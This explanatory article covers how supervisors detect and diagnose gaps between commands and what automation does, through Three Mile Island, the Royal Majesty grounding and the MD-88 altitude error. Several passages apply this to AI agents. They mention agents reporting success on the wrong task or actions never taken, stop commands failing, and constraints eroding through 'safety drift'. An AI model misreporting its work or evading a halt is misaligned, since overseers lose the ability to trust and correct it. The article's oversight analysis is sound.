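# How human supervisors notice and diagnose gaps between what they command and what automation or an AI agent does

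## Why an agent's observed behaviour can differ from what was commanded

In supervisory control, a person decides what a machine should do, a computer carries it out, and the person watches whether the computer does so properly. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human work of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do operators in nuclear power stations and officers on the bridges of modern ships. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal over several steps by using tools such as files, e-mail, code or a browser. Its user has much the same job as the pilot, which is to set the goal, watch, and intervene if necessary. In all these settings, the person who does this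 job is called the supervisor.

A divergence occurs when the system does something other than what the supervisor commanded, whether or not anyone notices. It can occur without a breakdown. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a summary of their research on pilots and cockpit computers, Woods and Sarter (1998) report that designers confronted with such cases tend to reply that the equipment "performed as designed". That can be true, but the supervisor still has to work out why the machine did what it did, and quite different causes look alike to the supervisor.

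### The loop between person and machine

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee maker to explain the supervisor's position. A person who fills the machine, sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop, because the machine runs with nobody watching. A driver in city traffic with a manual gearbox is in the loop, because they control the car directly. Supervising lies between the two, and Barshi, who studies pilots and astronauts at NASA, calls it being on the loop. Someone supervising the coffee maker all night would need an indication of its current state. They would also need to know the order of its states and what might prevent it from reaching the next one.

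Suppose a coffee maker has one button and one lamp. The supervisor presses the button (command), the machine heats water and pumps it through the coffee (execution), and the lamp lights up (display). The supervisor takes the light to mean that the machine is brewing (interpretation) and presses the button again if the cup is about to overflow (correction). Then the loop starts over. The lag is the time between a command and the moment the supervisor can observe its effect, so a slow lamp adds to it, as does a slow pump.

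For larger systems, Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What Supervisory Control Is"), follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in dividing the computer's work between two machines. The first interprets the person's orders, passes them to the second, and turns the signals that come back into a readable display. The second is close to the process and controls it. An AI agent roughly fits this scheme, with the language model in the first role and the tools that change files or send messages in the second. The model that interprets the instruction usually also writes the progress report, so if it misreads the instruction, it can report success even though it did the wrong task.

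### One symptom, five causes

The supervisor now presses the button to stop the coffee maker, and coffee keeps running into the cup.

The command may not have taken effect yet. After someone switches off a pump, water that has already reached the filter will still drip through. Similarly, an AI agent in the middle of a long operation, such as copying a large folder, may not process a new message until the operation ends.

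The machine may also be in a mode in which a command has a different effect from the one the supervisor intended. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it interprets inputs and what it does next. When a coffee maker's timer is on, for example, a button might cancel tomorrow's brew but not today's. An agent might act on new messages at once in one setting and queue them until the current task ends in another.

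Observed behaviour may differ from the command because of a control conflict, in which two controllers, human or automatic, act on the same system towards incompatible states. For example, one person stops a pump, and a second person, who wants coffee, sees it halt and restarts it from a phone. For an AI agent, the other controller could be a scheduled job that restarts it or a second agent with its own instructions.

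The instruction may also never have registered, because the press was too light to close the switch. AI agents can lose instructions in ways that coffee makers cannot. For example, context compaction, which shortens an agent's working record when it grows too long, can drop earlier instructions. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "safety drift" for the erosion of an agent's constraints as it works.

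Finally, the display may be wrong. If a pump has stopped but its indicator lamp is still lit, a supervisor watching the lamp from across the room may keep trying to stop it. If the lamp goes dark while the pump is still running, the supervisor sees no sign of a problem. With an AI agent, the display is often the agent's own running account of its work. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes how that account can diverge from the real state of the system when nothing checks the results against an authoritative record.

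| Why it is still acting | Observation that separates this cause from the others |
|---|---|
| The command is still on its way | The activity ends by itself within the usual lag, without a second command |
| The system is in a mode that interprets the command differently | The system registers the command, and the same command works after a change of mode |
| Another controller is overriding the command | The activity stops and then resumes, and the log holds a command that the supervisor never gave |
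| The system lost or misread the instruction | The usual lag has passed, and the instruction is missing from the system's current record or stands there with a changed meaning |
| The display is out of date or false | A direct look at the cup, the folder or the outbox shows that the activity has ended |

Looking directly at the system is a sensible first check, because most other checks rely on a display being right. A slow command looks the same as a lost one until the system's usual lag has passed, so a supervisor who doesn't know that lag can't tell them apart by waiting. The natural reaction is to repeat the command, which can make things worse. If a supervisor presses the button on a one-button coffee maker to stop it, then presses again during the lag, the second press restarts the machine. The delay has now become a mode problem, but the supervisor still sees coffee running into a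 cup, just as before.

### Why more modes demand more attention

A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the device is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* explains that this requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes. The underlying problem is mode confusion, a mismatch between the mode the system is in and the mode the supervisor believes it is in, which researchers have since represented in formal models. Early work dealt with devices like word processors, which changed only when the user did something, so forgetting the mode caused no harm until the next keystroke.

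Sarter and Woods argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), and in a later version titled *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), that this account no longer fit cockpit automation. Their main example is the flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing. It offered at least five methods of changing altitude, so a pilot had to know what each one did, when to use it and how to switch smoothly between them, and also keep track of which one was active. Newer systems also spread their annunciations, the signals that show the operator a mode or a change of mode, over several displays that each covered one part of the system, whereas older systems could show the mode in one fixed place.

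The same action could also have different effects. Sarter and Woods count at least three ways to enter a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft holds its speed by adjusting its pitch, and the automation ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. One is to select a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target. Numeric entries could be ambiguous too. On one aircraft, pilots entered vertical speed and flight path angle through the same display, where a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost identical to one of 2.5 degrees. Pilots could tell which they had commanded only from the mode indication.

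On this account, the demand rises most because the modes of an advanced system can change without a command from the pilot. The system switches modes when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or when it intervenes to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. Forgetting a word processor's mode matters only when the user acts, but in an aircraft that changes modes by itself, doing nothing can also be a mistake. The supervisor now has to anticipate what the system will do as well as remember the last command. Pilots need to predict when a change is due so that they look at the right indicator at the right time, though they don't need to watch the annunciations throughout the flight. During a final approach, many changes come in quick succession while the crew is busy with other work.

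More capable automation also works for longer between an input and any visible result, so a wrong setting can go unnoticed for a long time. The supervisor then discovers the problem through an automation surprise, the moment when they see the automation do something unexpected, often well after the divergence began. According to Woods and Sarter, such surprises are most likely when three things coincide: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its user does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

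All three can hold for an AI agent. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) compares students' reactions when the general-purpose agent OpenClaw wrote files or sent e-mails without warning to the surprises pilots experience with cockpit automation. It says that such an agent can take a wider range of actions than cockpit automation, and that users will find them harder to anticipate. Sarter and Woods found that pilots with more time on the automation were better at choosing among its modes. In contrast, *Configuration Work* (2025), on language models in everyday work, found that the models kept surprising people after repeated use, and that people could not turn their practice into anything they would call expertise. A plausible reason is that a flight management system has a long but finite list of modes, which an airline can teach, and a language model has no such list. If so, ordinary users of agents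 cannot expect training to help them as much as it helps pilots.

Sarter and Woods observed several pilots who entered a new target into the flight management system without activating a mode that would pursue it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. The pilots had treated the automation like a human crew member, who would assume that a new target is meant to be reached. This habit probably carries over to AI agents without much change. Because an agent accepts ordinary language, it encourages the same assumption far more strongly.

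### Noticing, explaining and acting in time

Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Diagnosis is finding which cause produced it. Neither is worth much unless the supervisor can still change the outcome, and all the steps draw on the same stock of time:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} + \text{lag} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time it takes to give the corrective command, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the divergence until the damage is permanent. Suppose an AI agent begins to copy the wrong version of a set of records and will delete the originals ten minutes later. The supervisor notices after four minutes and spends five finding out why. Giving the corrective command takes half a minute, and the agent needs one more minute to respond. The total is ten and a half minutes, so the originals are deleted before the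 correction takes effect, even though the supervisor diagnosed the problem correctly.

Halting the agent before investigating would have taken five and a half minutes. Whether a supervisor can do that depends on what the machine is doing at the time. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a process should shut down automatically if this is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. She also considered how quickly a process can fail. If it can run safely without intervention for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response can be built and failure would be unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built. Most AI agents are simpler to stop than an aircraft in flight, although stopping one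 partway through a transfer of records can leave the records in disorder.

Halting first also assumes that the halt works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of ways that interactions between people and agents go wrong, has a separate entry for cases in which someone recognises the problem but their attempt to stop or override the agent does not restore control. Stop messages sent to deployed agents have failed like this.

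In aviation, detecting a problem often takes up most of the time available to respond to it. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be too little time to recover. According to Sarter and Woods, the crew in the 1990 Bangalore crash, one of the accidents in which OPEN DESCENT played a part, discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

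### Lost practice and missing feedback

Bainbridge's explanation for why supervisors are so often late starts with how designers divide the work. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But the operator had stayed capable of taking over by doing the routine work. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. This also makes diagnosis harder, because when the process responds badly, the operator cannot easily tell whether something is wrong with the system or they have misjudged their own action.

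Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people more easily recall what they use often. An operator in active control also has a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have time to do this. Closer monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

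Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, whose operators had once run them by hand. She worried that a later generation would not have those skills. Many users of AI agents already lack the equivalent skills, because people can give an agent a task they have never done themselves, such as writing a program.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted most of these symptoms but disputed their cause, which he took to be a lack of continual feedback. Without it, people may not know whether the system has received their request, whether it is carrying the request out properly, or whether a problem is developing. He compared a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. In both cases, the captain is no longer the one flying. If a fault develops slowly, the autopilot compensates silently until it reaches its limit, whereas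 the first officer would probably remark at some point that the aircraft seems to need more and more correction. Norman also cited a real accident, involving no automation, in which a first officer failed to realise that a captain who seldom answered anyway had become incapacitated.

Norman wanted machines to give feedback by commenting on their work as a good colleague does, though he admitted that nobody knew how to build such a machine. He meant more than making information available. In his autopilot cases, the control wheel had been turning in front of the crew, but for a long time nobody paid attention to it. Adding another indicator or alarm would not have met his demand either, and he gave the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform people.

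Norman's argument rests on three accidents and incidents and two thought experiments. These show that a lack of feedback can cause trouble with or without automation, but not that more feedback would make up for lost practice. Feedback helps a supervisor detect and diagnose a divergence faster, but it does not restore forgotten flying skills. Bainbridge also doubted that operators would keep watching a display that almost never shows a problem. Norman later came closer to her position. In an essay on self-driving cars, he recalled his old article as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent.

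AI agents can now supply the running commentary that Norman found missing, in plain language and in as much detail as a supervisor wants. But Norman's first officer had his own eyes and instruments, whereas an agent's commentary comes from the same model that chose the actions. The commentary can be consistent with the model's reasoning and still not match the actual state of the files. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* therefore proposes an independent layer of control between a model's intended action and its execution. Without such a layer, supervisors have to check the files themselves.

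## Three Mile Island and the Royal Majesty: displays that hid a divergence

A supervisor whose display is wrong has little reason to check the system itself. In March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania worked for more than two hours without knowing that an open valve was draining the reactor's cooling water. In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a map display for nearly a day and a half while the ship drifted away from the displayed position. Neither machine was doing what its supervisors had commanded, and both crews could have discovered this from other evidence they had.

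### The valve that stayed open

At Three Mile Island, water under high pressure carried heat away from the reactor core. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too high and was supposed to close once the pressure had fallen. If the valve failed to close, the operators could shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

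At 4 a.m. on 28 March, water stopped flowing to the plant's steam generators, and the turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure climbed to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 more than normal, and the relief valve opened. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on the website of a local citizens' group, the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205. It stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

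A lamp in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the lamp showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so it looked the same whether or not the valve obeyed. The plant had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open about a year earlier, but the lamp could not reveal that fault if it happened again.

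Fourteen seconds into the accident, one of the operators saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running, but he missed two lights that correctly showed that closed valves were blocking the water. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The crew took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed and open them.

Meanwhile, an emergency system had automatically begun injecting water into the reactor. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100, which made sense to them at the time. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, more than a third of the reactor cooling system's capacity. The operators shut the block valve 2 hours and 22 minutes after the accident began. Much of the core had been without water for long periods that day, and the commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90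 per cent of the fuel rods. It concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection system alone.

### Why the other instruments did not correct the lamp

Steam escaping through the relief valve heats the pipe beyond it, so a thermometer on that pipe should have exposed the fault. But the pipe had already been hot for weeks because of a leak the crew knew about. The plant's procedure required them to shut the block valve if the temperature there exceeded 130°F, and they had not done so. No one had given them adequate information about how hot the pipe would get after the relief valve opened normally. A high reading was therefore as consistent with the old leak, or with a relief valve that had opened briefly and closed again, as with one that was still open.

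The water level in the pressuriser was more misleading, because it prompted the wrong action. Operators had learned to treat it as a sign of how much water the reactor held. However, with a hole at the top of the pressuriser, the pressure fell until water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained to prevent the system from "going solid", which means filling completely and losing the steam cushion that absorbs changes in pressure. So when the level rose, they reduced the flow of water.

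No instrument showed the water level around the core. The control room displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure, and an operator could have worked out from the two together that the water was boiling. But nothing on the panel combined the readings for them, and according to the commission, the operators had never been specifically trained in the dangers of this condition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its own summary of the accident, describes the other information available to them as inadequate or misleading.

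More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind and at one point jammed. Even before the accident, a lit alarm meant little in the control room. One shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 lit.

It is not entirely clear what prompted the crew to shut the block valve. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the supervisor's suggestion prompted it, it may have helped to have someone who had not spent two hours trusting the lamp. If the crew had run out of other ideas, they acted before they had a diagnosis. Either way, shutting the block valve was a low-risk test. It would stop the leak if the relief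 valve was open and do little harm if it was already closed.

After the leak was stopped, they still did not know what state the reactor was in. The commission found that even after senior staff took charge, they took a long time to recognise the damage to the core. NRC staff reached the site within hours, but the agency needed about two days to understand how serious the accident was.

### A ship that followed its map

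The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered a programmed route, using positions from a satellite receiver to correct for wind and current. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable began to come loose about 52 minutes after departure. Within about 20 more minutes, the receiver lost its satellite signal for the rest of the voyage.

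It then switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from the last known position, the compass heading and the speed. The receiver signaled this change in two ways. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and its screen showed "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters. The screen was about three inches high and stood in the chart room behind the main console. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

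The autopilot did not detect the change. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark. STN Atlas expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to keep sending plausible coordinates labeled as coming from a satellite receiver. The industry's data standard had no agreed code for this type of receiver when it switched to dead reckoning, and each company had made its own assumption. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the map on the console showed the ship on course.

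A further safeguard should have caught the error. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same compass and the same speed sensor. If $w$ is the velocity that wind and current add to the ship's calculated motion, then after a time $t$:

$$x_{\text{receiver}} - x_{\text{autopilot}} \approx 0, \qquad x_{\text{true}} - x_{\text{receiver}} = \int_0^t w(s)\,ds$$

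The alarm depended on the first difference, which stayed near zero however far the ship drifted. The second difference was the actual error, and nothing on board calculated it. This error had reached 17 nautical miles when the ship ran aground after more than 34 hours at sea. It had grown by an average of half a nautical mile per hour, while the ship travelled at about 14 to 19 knots.

The officers had reason to trust the alarm, because it had worked during earlier problems with the receiver. When buildings or the ship's own structure blocked part of the signal, the position would jump, the map would jerk across the screen, and the alarm would usually sound. The crew had learned to expect these signs when the position was wrong. The shipping company had moved the antenna a few months earlier to reduce these interruptions, and its cable now lay across an open roof where someone could trip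 over it. The NTSB could not determine what had damaged the cable.

### The evidence on the bridge

The ship carried a second receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. It worked throughout the voyage and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. The ship must have drifted well over ten miles off course by then, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately checking one receiver against the other. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the satellite receiver, so the chart had the same error as the map and agreed with it.

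At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare on the water prevented him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was the entrance buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the entrance, which happened to appear at the time and bearing he had predicted. When the captain called to ask whether he had seen the entrance buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and did not mention that he had been unable to confirm this.

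The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy. He told the captain that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and suggested that the radar might not have picked up the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but did not act on it. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket Island and would not normally be visible to ships in the proper lanes.

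Two other instruments could have warned the second officer. He had set the radar to a six-mile range, too short to show Nantucket. The depth alarm was at zero, a setting for use in harbour, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

At 10:20 p.m., the ship veered unexpectedly. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry it out. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Once the captain had a reason to doubt the map, one look at the radar was enough to detect the error. Comparing the two receivers after the grounding showed that the error was at least 15 miles and where it came from.

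### A command, an estimate and a measurement

The lamp at Three Mile Island showed the command to close the valve as if the valve had closed, so it became misleading the moment the valve failed to close. The map on the Royal Majesty went wrong more slowly. It showed an estimated position as if it were a measured one, and the estimate became steadily worse because it left out wind and current. For the first hour after the signal was lost, the position was still almost right, so a quick check soon after the failure might have found nothing suspicious.

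| What the display reports | Example | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A command | The signal to close the relief valve | That the valve received the signal and stayed open |
| An estimate | A position by dead reckoning | That a current has carried the ship sideways |
| A measured state | A sensor on the valve itself, or a satellite position | A fault in the sensor, or a change in something it does not measure |

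Accurate measurements can mislead too. The pressuriser gauge correctly showed the water level rising, but the operators took it as a measure of the water in the whole reactor. A display may also contain less information than the supervisor assumes if it shows a message rather than a sensor reading, as when an AI agent reports an action it did not take.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that control rooms show the actual position of valves. It also asked for instruments that covered the reactor's full temperature range, and for computers that displayed the key measurements clearly, with diagnostic warnings. Until plants had these, it suggested grouping the most important readings on one panel, with a copy in the shift supervisor's office. Grouping them was sensible, because operators might have missed another reading among more than 100 alarms. The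 commission thought a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

The NTSB wanted ships' navigation systems to take positions from several independent receivers, compare them, and alert the crew when they disagreed or the data became invalid. It also asked for critical alarms that continue until someone turns them off, and for systematic studies of how each installation could fail. It believed such a study would probably have revealed the problem with the Royal Majesty's autopilot before the ship sailed.

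An independent measurement is valuable because the fault that corrupts the first display does not affect it. The officers had a map, a paper chart, a satellite receiver and an alarm that stayed silent. All four seemed to agree, but they depended on the same compass, speed sensor and old position. Loran-C used different signals from different transmitters, and its error did not grow as the ship drifted.

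It was less precise, however. Near Bermuda, the two receivers normally differed by half a mile to a mile, so an alarm that compared them using the 200-metre limit would have sounded constantly. With a limit of one mile, and drift at the average rate, the alarm would have sounded after about two hours, still leaving the crew more than 30 hours to act. A disagreement between two receivers also doesn't show which is wrong. To find out, the officers would have needed a third source, such as the radar, the depth of the water or the lights on shore.

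### Would better-trained crews have noticed?

One could object that both crews had enough information and that competent people would have used it. This is largely right for the ship. The NTSB found that ordinary good practice on approaching land would have prevented the grounding, and it named the second officer's failure to respond to several cues as part of the probable cause. The display's design does not excuse his conduct, since he had lookouts, a second radar and a working receiver, and he gave the captain false information.

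The case is weaker for Three Mile Island. The plant's operator licence candidates scored above the national average in the NRC's examinations, and its training met the NRC's standard. But the simulator they trained on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, so the operators had never practised with the pattern that misled them.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. As at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell while the level rose. The operators shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, which shows that a crew could find the fault much sooner than the one at Three Mile Island did. But they had also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level, and they were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power. Thirteen months before Three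 Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company issued none. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and it had not told its customers.

The NRC's investigators concluded that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed the procedure for a loss of coolant. The commission replied that for more than two hours the operators did not recognise that they were losing coolant, so they did not think the procedure applied. The procedure was of little use to them because it began after that diagnosis. The commission also found the procedures inconsistent and misleading.

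Even so, the commission wrote that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems", by which it meant the manufacturers, managers and regulators as well as the operators. It also considered the training greatly deficient. Operators who had practised comparing pressure with temperature could have recognised that the water was boiling, even with the same lamp on the panel. Better training would probably have shortened the accident, although the lamp would still not have shown whether the valve was closed.

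Training would have had to be different on the Royal Majesty, where the officers needed the habit of looking for a change that almost never happened, on a receiver that had worked well for three years. They were experienced (the captain had been going to sea for 32 years), and their testimony showed that they understood the letters SOL and DR and had seen them before. They also read coordinates from the same screen every hour. The NTSB recommended formal training for them, but it also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. It concluded that if the installer had connected the external alarm, the officers would have learned of the antenna fault shortly after leaving Bermuda.

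## The MD-88 altitude error: how a mode confusion arises

The lamp at Three Mile Island and the map on the Royal Majesty gave their crews false information. A supervisor can also lose track of a machine whose displays are correct. NASA researcher Everett Palmer described such a case in his 1995 paper "Oops, it didn't arm". It came from a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there, but the aircraft climbed to about 5,500 because of the way the autopilot's modes interacted. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, retells the case mode by mode and uses it to try out a method for finding such problems during design.

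### A climb that did not stop

A climb depended on two settings, the pitch mode and altitude capture. In the VERT SPD pitch mode, the aircraft climbed at a chosen number of feet per minute, and in IAS it climbed at whatever rate kept its airspeed constant. The ALT HLD mode kept it at its present altitude. An aircraft climbing in VERT SPD or IAS would level off at the altitude the crew had dialled in only if capture was armed, and would otherwise keep climbing.

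The autopilot also had a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, which it entered by itself shortly before the target altitude to level the aircraft off smoothly. When it entered this mode, it disarmed altitude capture.

The crew had abandoned a landing and were level at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000. The captain dialled in the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, and selected VERT SPD at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to ALT CAP to begin levelling off, and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into VERT SPD. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed the climb rate, but now it cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture disarmed the autopilot would no longer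 stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed ALT HLD and switched off the automatic throttle. The aircraft levelled off while a voice warning repeated "altitude".

Nobody can see a mode change and react to it in a tenth of a second. According to *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the case, the captain had just looked at the altimeter and the mode display and was already reaching for the wheel when the mode changed. He had checked the right instrument slightly too early. He then had another chance to notice the change, because the window that had shown the armed capture was blank for the rest of the climb. At 4,000 feet per minute, the last 900 feet or so would have taken about 14 seconds.

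His remark was also a wrong diagnosis. The capture had armed, and it stayed armed until the autopilot dropped it. The window would be blank at 5,000 feet whether the capture had never armed or had armed and then been dropped, so looking at it then would not have corrected him. A pilot who believes the capture never armed will probably check more carefully next time that it arms, but that check would not have prevented this error.

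Palmer concluded that the crews he studied knew what the aircraft was doing but not what the automation was doing, as New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* reports. He wanted a display of the aircraft's predicted vertical path in place of the cryptic mode labels. On such a display, the captain might have seen the path run through 5,000 feet as soon as he turned the wheel. (The article also blames a wrong thrust setting, which doesn't fit Rushby's account. Palmer's paper covered two surprises, and the article has probably merged them.)

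### The autopilot and the captain's belief as two machines

A finite-state machine is a list of states and rules that specify the next state for each current state and input. Both the autopilot and a pilot's beliefs about it can be described this way. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, draw the two machines side by side. The pilot's machine has three states: holding an altitude, climbing towards a limit, and climbing without one. In this machine, changing the pitch mode between VERT SPD and IAS never affects the limit.

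The autopilot has four states because "climbing towards a limit" covers two. In one, capture is armed and the target is still some way off. In the other, the autopilot is in ALT CAP. Selecting VERT SPD keeps the limit in the first state but removes it in the second, so a pilot who thinks of them as one state cannot predict the effect of the wheel.

The table follows the captain's inputs. What he believed is a reconstruction from this simple model.

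| Event | Autopilot's pitch mode | Capture armed? | Captain's belief | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Captain sets 5,000 feet and selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | Yes | Climb will stop at 5,000 | Agree |
| 2. Captain presses IAS | IAS | Yes | Climb will stop at 5,000 | Agree |
| 3. Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | ALT CAP | No | Climb will stop at 5,000 | Agree about what will happen |
| 4. Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | VERT SPD | No | Climb will stop at 5,000 | **The two part** |
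| 5. Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | VERT SPD | No | Aircraft should be level | **The difference shows in the flight path** |
| 6. Captain presses ALT HLD | ALT HLD | No | Aircraft will level off | Agree again, but too high |

Rushby's test for agreement is a single condition:

$$\text{capture on, as the pilot believes} \iff (\text{capture armed}) \lor (\text{pitch mode} = \text{ALT CAP})$$

The captain's mental model matches the autopilot's behavior for the first three steps and fails at the fourth. The autopilot enters ALT CAP, a mode his model lacks, at step 3, but a mental model is supposed to leave out details that make no difference to operating the machine. ALT CAP would have made no difference if the captain had not touched the wheel.

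In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) say that mode confusion occurs when a system's observed behaviour does not match the user's mental model of that behaviour. They add that the surprise can come several inputs after the system enters a mode the user does not expect, and illustrate this with a toy machine that accepts two inputs, *a* and *b*. Given *a, a, a, a*, the machine produces the four outputs that its user expects. Given *a, b, a, a*, it enters an unexpected mode at the second input, but its outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth.

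The MD-88 behaved similarly over those last 900 feet. The wheel set the climb rate, as the captain expected. If he had adjusted the wheel again or gone back to IAS, the autopilot would have responded normally, and each response would have seemed to confirm that all was well.

Bredereke and Lankenau also express the requirement mathematically. Let $M$ be the machine and $B$ the behaviour its user believes in. The user is safe from surprise if

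$$\text{traces}(M) \subseteq \text{traces}(B) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{failures}(M) \subseteq \text{failures}(B)$$

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. The first condition means that the machine does nothing its user thinks impossible. An autopilot that never did anything would satisfy that condition, so a second is needed, which means that the machine must not refuse to do what the user relies on. The MD-88 broke the second condition when it did not level off. The definition also allows for uncertainty that users know they have. Someone who knows only that a machine will respond within a few seconds isn't surprised by any delay in that range.

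### Searching every sequence of inputs

Designers usually look for such problems by having test pilots fly simulated missions. The pilots can fly only a limited number of missions, and perhaps none of them will turn the wheel just after the switch to ALT CAP. Model checking replaces the pilot with a much simpler model, but it tries every possible sequence of inputs.

Rushby used Murφ (pronounced "Murphy"), a program from Stanford University, and wrote six rules for it. Four represent the pilot selecting VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD, or pressing the button that arms or disarms capture. The other two represent the aircraft nearing its target altitude and reaching it. The program applies every rule to the starting state and records each new state that results. It repeats this for each new state until there are no more or the condition for agreement fails. If the condition fails, it prints the sequence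 of events that led to the failure.

In the first sequence it printed, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears its target, and the pilot selects VERT SPD. The search took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The sequence doesn't include pressing the IAS button, so the captain's press of that button was not needed to produce the error.

The rules leave out speeds, climb rates and nearly all of the physics. They even permit the aircraft to reach an altitude before nearing it. Rushby accepts this because a model that allows everything the real system can do, and more, will include the real system's errors. Some of the errors the model produces may be impossible in practice, and the analyst then has to refine it to exclude them.

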